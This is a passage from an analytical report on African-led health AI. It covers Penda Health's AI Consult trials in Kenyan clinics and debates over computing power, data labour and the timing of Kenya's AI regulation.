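There are also reasons for caution about the error figures. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the visits, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. The physicians judged written records, not the visits themselves. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

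A more independent trial followed, funded by the Gates Foundation and sponsored by PATH, a global health nonprofit. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in designing or analysing the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

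The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", but that figure applies only to the adjusted odds, and the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

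The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a small improvement. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The model cost 4 cents per patient, and the AI group saved 15 cents per patient on antibiotics. But officers with the tool were no better at deciding which feverish patients needed antibiotics, or at diagnosing high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

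The tool improves what officers record and plan, and probably some of their decisions. Any benefit to patients over two weeks is too small for a trial of this size to detect. A model newer than GPT-4o might do better. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so clinics elsewhere may have more room to improve.

### What the clinics added to the model

The language model in AI Consult is foreign, and Penda neither trained nor fine-tuned it. Almost everything else came from Penda's staff and EasyClinic, which supplies its electronic records. They wrote the model's instructions, which cover Kenyan diseases, national guidelines and Penda's procedures. They also decided when the software should call the model and how serious a problem must be to interrupt an officer.

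In Penda's first version, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. For the second version, the team first planned to check notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. Testing showed that by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so the team moved the check earlier.

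Korom and colleagues also provide a rough measure of how much this local work helped. During the first month of the 2025 study, officers had the tool but little encouragement to use it, and treatment errors were only 4 percent lower than in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda fixed the software's slow responses that month, then sent colleagues to coach officers and showed each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. In the following weeks, with the same model, errors were 13 percent lower than in the other group. Officers also had more practice and faster software by then, and both estimates are imprecise, so coaching may not explain all of the change.

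The later trial added no incentives to follow the advice. Officers fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that the experts reviewed and ignored nearly a quarter. This limited compliance might be one reason the effect on patients was so hard to see.

In 2019 and 2020, before it used a language model, Penda built simple decision trees into its records, with reminders for common conditions. Within a year, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from 40 percent to over 90 percent, though other quality work was going on at the same time. The decision trees covered only a few conditions, whereas GPT-4o can comment on almost any visit.

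Local instructions did not remove every foreign assumption. Some officers asked Penda to align the advice with Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure. Others wanted the tool to suggest drugs they could get. Qhala warns about these faults, and they appeared in a tool that Kenyan clinicians had helped design.

A strong model is still hard to replace. AI Consult needs an internet connection, which many rural clinics can't rely on, so other teams are building tools that work offline. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on the device and looks up medical documents. The developers made the search for relevant passages much more precise, but the answers did not improve. On a set of Kenyan questions, the small model included more of the key facts without the documents than with them. Good local material therefore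 does little if the model can't use it well.

*Aletheia* (2026) describes a tool that suggests diagnoses offline. Its Ugandan developers built it by fine-tuning Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Two clinicians on the team are trying it in their own practice, and the developers plan a study with at least 500 patients. They based the likelihood of each diagnosis on their own clinical knowledge because they didn't have data from a large group of local patients.

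AI Consult supports Gitau's view that people close to a problem should define it, since the same foreign model did much more good once people in Nairobi had worked out how to use it. It is also evidence against the idea that Africans must train their own models before AI can help their clinics. AI Consult is African-led in its aims and design, which is the least demanding of this report's three senses of the term.

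Some Africans working on health AI would want more than that. *The test African health AI keeps failing* (2026), an opinion article in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, proposes judging projects partly by who helped define the problem and who owns the data. Penda does well on the first criterion. On data ownership, it removes patients' names and other identifiers before the notes reach GPT-4o, but OpenAI owns the model. Annie Hartley, who leads a global health AI laboratory, told TechCabal, "We cannot rely on other countries to make these tools for us."

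Penda designed AI Consult to work with any model, so it could leave OpenAI if prices rose, although it would have to test the alerts again with the replacement. But the three models that did best on AfriMed-QA all came from American companies. Penda would probably have to switch to another foreign supplier unless it could afford to run a downloadable model on its own computers.

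## Talent, computing power and the timing of regulation

A clinic that runs its own model needs computers and people to maintain them. Much of Gitau's policy work is about how African countries could get both. In February 2024, Qubit Hub published a paper with a framework for thinking about this. The paper thanks nine contributors, including Gitau and Kitonga.

### The four horsemen

Qubit Hub's "four horsemen of AI" framework covers data, digital infrastructure, talent and markets. Data includes the history and context that make up a data system. Infrastructure covers data centres, internet connections and chip-making. Talent means the people who build AI and those who use it to get more work done. A market exists when people know about AI products, find them useful and pay enough to keep the makers in business.

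A shortage of data, computing power, engineers or customers holds back the others. A start-up with excellent recordings in Luo still needs computers and engineers to train a model, and customers to pay for the result.

The paper's figures are now more than two years old. Africa had 95 of the 5,065 data centres in one global directory, or just under 2 percent, though it has 17 percent of the world's people. This count is a crude measure of computing power, because one data centre can hold hundreds of times as much as another. African start-ups of every kind raised about $3 billion from venture capitalists in 2023, while the American AI company Anthropic alone secured as much as $4 billion.

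In *Africa's Ambitious Machines*, Siddiqi criticises a different article on Africa's readiness for AI because it treats AI as one thing with one set of preconditions. The objection partly applies to Gitau's argument too, because the four horsemen describe what an AI industry needs better than what a user needs. A clinic that sends its notes to GPT-4o, for example, needs electronic records and a reliable connection, but not a data centre in its own country.

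### Computing power and money in 2026

Abiero says in *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers*, a brief for Qhala, that the United States and China control nearly 90 percent of the world's high-performance computing and that Africa has less than 1 percent.

The World Economic Forum estimates that Africans will need 7 million more GPU hours over three years than they can get, according to Villpress. A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI computing. Three years is about 26,000 hours, so roughly 270 GPUs running continuously would cover the shortfall. Raymond Ononiwu, whose company Horus Labs is building AI infrastructure in Rwanda, says in the podcast *An African Perspective for Building AI for Global South* (Singh and Ononiwu, 2026) that one rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs about $4 million. Such a rack typically holds 72 GPUs, so four racks would be enough in theory, at about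 $16 million plus power, cooling and staff.

That is not much money for a continent, which suggests that governments could fix the shortage African researchers face today, even though they could not match the American labs. By Ononiwu's rough figures, OpenAI needed 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs for about two months to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. Africa's entire three-year shortfall is equivalent to between two and five such training runs, although today's chips do far more in an hour.

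Governments have been more willing to announce AI plans than to fund them. Kimumwe reports in *Rethinking Africa’s Approach to the Politics of AI Governance and Regulation* that Kenya estimated its national AI strategy would cost 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion) over five years, but set aside no money for it in the 2026/27 budget. The budget gives the whole technology sector 8.6 billion shillings, mainly for broadband, digital skills and online government services, which is less than a third of the strategy's average annual cost. Abiero describes a proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would be 20 times what African start-ups raised in 2023.

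### Learning AI without machines

In 2024 Gitau and Kitonga wrote that very few African institutions taught AI or machine learning. Some countries had no courses, so students had to move or study online, and many could not afford to move. They asked for first-rate courses in every country and a larger share of women in the field.

Courses help less if students can't practise. Villpress reports that an African researcher may wait up to six days between changes to a model, while a researcher in a G7 country can make one every 30 minutes. At those rates, the G7 researcher can try 16 ideas in an eight-hour day, and the African researcher can try about five in a month. Ononiwu doubts that boot camps produce much talent. He compares AI to car repair, which people learn where they can buy cheap cars and parts, find a manual and rent an expensive tool for two days.

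Qubit Hub, which Data2X describes as a communal research lab for African innovators, applies similar reasoning. Its members work on data analysis, machine learning, physics and policy. Sharing suits expensive equipment that each team needs only occasionally, since ten teams that each need a machine one day in ten can share one. But a lab in Nairobi can't replace university departments across the continent.

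The 2024 paper also described an opportunity in data labelling, in which workers mark up examples for an AI system to learn from. It suggested that basic labelling could do for Africa what call centres did for India, and could pay a worker up to $700 a month. Qubit Hub took the $700 figure from Abdessalam Jaldi of the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank.

Reported pay in Kenya has been much lower. In January 2023, TIME magazine found that Kenyans who labelled violent and sexually abusive text for OpenAI, through a contractor called Sama, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, or roughly $260 to $390 a month for a 45-hour week. In its paper, Qubit Hub calls the conditions in such cases "horrible", notes that workers had gone to court for better pay, and suggests that African labour law may need rethinking.

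Qhala's more recent writing puts the protection of data workers first. Abiero wants governments to require fair pay, contracts and management for them, and to hold large AI companies responsible for conditions at their subcontractors. She also warns that automation threatens entry-level jobs, which probably include basic labelling.

### Build first, regulate later

In March 2024 Gitau and Kitonga used the four horsemen to argue that strict AI regulation should wait. They wrote that most African countries had almost none of what they would need to enforce AI rules effectively. Strict rules would therefore achieve little, distract governments from the shortages of data, computers and skills, and discourage the few existing companies. They accepted that regulation would come eventually, but thought privacy and data protection laws would be enough until then. Without a change of priorities, they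 wrote, "there will be no ecosystem to regulate". Qubit Hub's paper cites M-PESA as a service that grew before the rules caught up.

This reasoning applies better to the people who build AI than to the people AI affects. A two-person start-up in Nairobi might well close if it had to register and audit every model. But lenders using imported software can refuse a Kenyan a loan whether or not Kenya has an AI industry. Privacy law also does nothing about a data labeller's wages.

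In *Should we regulate AI in Africa?*, Kaberi (2024) had already posted the paper to the mailing list of KICTANet, a Kenyan think tank on technology policy, and asked whether regulation would stifle innovation. Lawrence Muchilwa had no strong opinion on regulating immediately but wanted the right foundations, so that "we don't play catch up later on" with rogue AI systems. Muchilwa compared the choice to China's approach to intellectual property, which by some accounts helped its factories improve but also led to counterfeit goods reaching Africa, and called it a gamble.

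Adam Lane asked which gaps the law had. If someone makes a fake video that starts a riot, for example, existing law may already cover it, or it may be unclear who is liable. Tevin Mwenda, one of the paper's contributors, replied that the greater danger was being left behind. Mwenda argued that African governments that regulate young industries tend to copy laws from rich countries or serve vested interests, and wanted a national strategy first, along with tax breaks for AI start-ups.

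Lane's question is the most useful of these because a government can answer it for each harm separately, without deciding whether it is for or against regulation in general.

Kimumwe, writing for the digital rights group CIPESA, wants African countries to pass laws specific to AI. The article also weakens the claim that data protection law is enough. Forty African countries have such laws, but many of the regulators lack secure funding and answer to political appointees, and a law offers little protection if its regulator can't afford to enforce it. This should also worry supporters of new AI laws, because a new AI regulator would probably run short of money too. Kimumwe adds that the African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data, adopted in 2014, took almost nine years to come into force.

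### What Qhala now tells governments

Gitau's emphasis seems to have shifted since then. CNBC Africa's *Can Africa lead the next wave of AI development?* (2025) is a machine-written summary of an interview with her, so the wording is not hers. It adds funding and governance to Africa's needs and says governments must put their AI policies into practice. In the conversation Data2X paraphrased in January 2026, she favoured guardrails that manage real risks while leaving room for experiment. She also described governments as both customers for local AI and regulators of it.

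Her organisation now trains policymakers. Between late 2025 and early 2026, its nonprofit arm, Qhala Trust, ran "AI 101" masterclasses for them in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya, and required that 40 percent of participants be women. In Lagos, officials worked through a simulation of AI-controlled traffic. In Pretoria, they proposed uses for AI and rated the risk of each. They rated a multilingual chatbot and a leak detector for water pipes low to moderate, and a system for the population register high. Rating each use separately suits the "real risks" approach because it lets a government regulate identity records strictly without putting the same burden on a leak detector.

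The clearest contrast with 2024 is in *Inclusive AI Governance*, a brief for Qhala by Gitau's colleague Wamicha (2026). Wamicha says governments should build in human rights protections and oversight "from the earliest stages" of developing and using AI. The recommendations include assessments of what an algorithm might do to people, independent oversight, and a dedicated regulator or a committee from several ministries. Abiero's brief expands the four horsemen to six pillars by adding governance and investment.

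Gitau wrote neither brief, so they can't prove that she has changed her mind. Her 2024 article opposed "hard-core" regulation but did not reject all rules. Some of the argument has also stayed the same. Abiero, like Mwenda, warns against copying European law and wants sandboxes where start-ups can test products under supervision. But Qhala now treats governance as part of what makes an industry grow, whereas the 2024 article treated it as something to add after that growth.

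### What Kenya and the African Union have adopted

The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, and an Africa AI Council followed in late 2025. The strategy allows until the end of 2026 to set up institutions and find money, and schedules the main projects for 2027 to 2030. Kenya adopted its own strategy in 2025. Both strategies are plans that don't bind companies.

A Kenyan bill would have gone much further. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) reports that the bill borrowed heavily from the European Union's AI Act. It proposed a commissioner who could inspect AI systems and obtain their training data. Companies could be fined up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000)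 or a percentage of turnover, and people who made harmful deepfakes could go to prison for up to two years.

The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October. The committee thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a sector that was still developing, Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. Gitau and Kitonga had made almost the same argument two and a half years earlier. By December a Senate committee was recommending that legislation wait for a national AI policy, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*.

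Kenya is therefore close to where Gitau and Kitonga wanted it in 2024, with a Data Protection Act that covers some automated decisions and no dedicated AI law. iAfrica reports that in February 2026 the High Court issued an order in response to an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatens privacy and equality. *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a government technical committee's proposal for a national defence against deepfakes and other AI-enabled threats. Tackling deepfakes separately is close to what Lane suggested.

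Postponing regulation was supposed to free the government to help the industry grow. The unfunded strategy and the government's tax policy suggest that this isn't happening. In July 2026 the technology site Techweez reported that Kenya's new Finance Act would raise the cost of software and cloud services by 25 percent. Start-ups that rent their computing power would face higher costs immediately.

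### How much to build

Gitau's idea of technology sovereignty leaves open how much of an AI system a country has to own. Ndemo and Ragnet want Kenya to own a lot of it. They want the country to control the basic layers, including fibre networks, data centres and cloud services, and to keep sensitive health, financial and government data inside its borders, but they welcome foreign capital and partners. They also propose data cooperatives, through which people could share in the money their data earns.

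Lane took nearly the opposite view on the KICTANet list. He saw little point in competing on computing power because few African businesses can pay for AI tools. He thought a company with unusual local data could rent foreign hardware and sell to a niche market.

Ononiwu's position is somewhere between these. He compares training a model to inventing an engine, and running one to operating a transport system every day. He thinks most countries should get their models from someone else and spend their money on the infrastructure to run them, as they would on roads and airports. They should start with a problem to solve rather than a number of GPUs to buy. He wants each country to decide which layers it needs to control, beginning with its data and the computers that process it. He also complains about countries that regulate AI before they have a single GPU cluster, which is close to Gitau's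 2024 position. His company would benefit if governments took his advice on infrastructure, but the distinction between training and running a model is sound.

Ononiwu disagrees most sharply with Ndemo and Ragnet over location. By his figures, electricity costs about 3 cents per kilowatt hour in Ethiopia and 8 or 9 cents in Virginia, where many American data centres are. But Ethiopia has a single fibre carrier, so a data centre there would have no other network to fall back on. Few countries have everything a data centre needs, so he wants neighbours to share regional centres. If Kenya required health records to stay in Kenya, a shared centre in another country could not hold them. To get round this, Ononiwu proposes a "data embassy", an agreement under which data stored abroad remains subject to the law of its home country.

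Okumu (2025), in *Africa should stop chasing frontier AI*, also rejects a race to build the largest models. Okumu, a surgeon, writes that a single radiologist in a Kenyan referral hospital may read hundreds of scans a day and needs a tool that sorts them quickly and reliably. Yet Okumu wants Africans to build foundational models for their own languages, and calls these models infrastructure. That is harder than Okumu suggests, since AfroLlama did worse across African languages than the foreign model it came from. Okumu also says that DeepSeek runs on ordinary hardware, but only its smaller versions do.

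According to the CNBC Africa summary, Gitau says Africa must invest in creating its own models or fall behind. It is unclear from the summary how large she thinks those models should be or whether she would count adapting a foreign one.

Other critics object to how the subject is framed. The writer Nanjala Nyabola told The Republic (2025) that leapfrogging is a "magic wand" and not a strategy, because it promises to fix Africans' problems without their participation. Gagliardone (2026), in *Flows Before Borders*, sees a double bind in which people urge Africa to embrace an AI future while telling it that it isn't ready. Mail & Guardian's *Africa must end the AI extraction economy now* (2025) warns that the continent could end up supplying raw data and buying back the products.

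*The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), an essay by Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke in Africa Is a Country, argues that talk of leapfrogging can draw attention to growth and away from debt, dependence on foreign infrastructure and the question of who owns the technology. It also expresses caution about sovereignty, because a government can declare authority over AI while still relying on foreign clouds and consultants, and may not use that authority to benefit its citizens.

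Some of this applies to Qubit Hub, whose 2024 paper says Africa can "leapfrog traditional models" of data infrastructure. It applies less to Gitau's proposed bargain, in which she asks for computing power and training because data has value. Qhala has also taken up the critics' language, and Abiero warns of "AI colonialism". Nyamnjoh and Timcke concede that a focus on dispossession can give too little attention to the choices Africans make, and taking a foreign company's money on good terms may be one of those choices.

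### When a foreign partner pulls back

Qhala accepted an engineer paid for by the OpenAI Foundation. This kind of arrangement brings in skills that Kenya's budget does not pay for, but it leaves the host vulnerable if the partner changes its plans. Microsoft closed its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi in October 2026, according to Techweez.

Access to the models themselves could also become less certain, because foreign companies might keep their strongest ones for internal use if they judge them too dangerous or too valuable to release.

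Customers in Europe and America would not get those models either. The loss might be modest for the uses that matter most to Gitau, since Penda's officers made fewer errors with a model that is now old. African researchers who want to work at the frontier would lose more, because they have no comparable laboratory at home. A Kenyan data centre would not help them, because it could not run a model whose owner refused to release it.

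Downloadable models offer some protection against a supplier switching off its service. Ononiwu suggests that developers fine-tune an open model on a rented American cloud and then move it to a local machine for daily use. They would still depend on someone else to release the next model.
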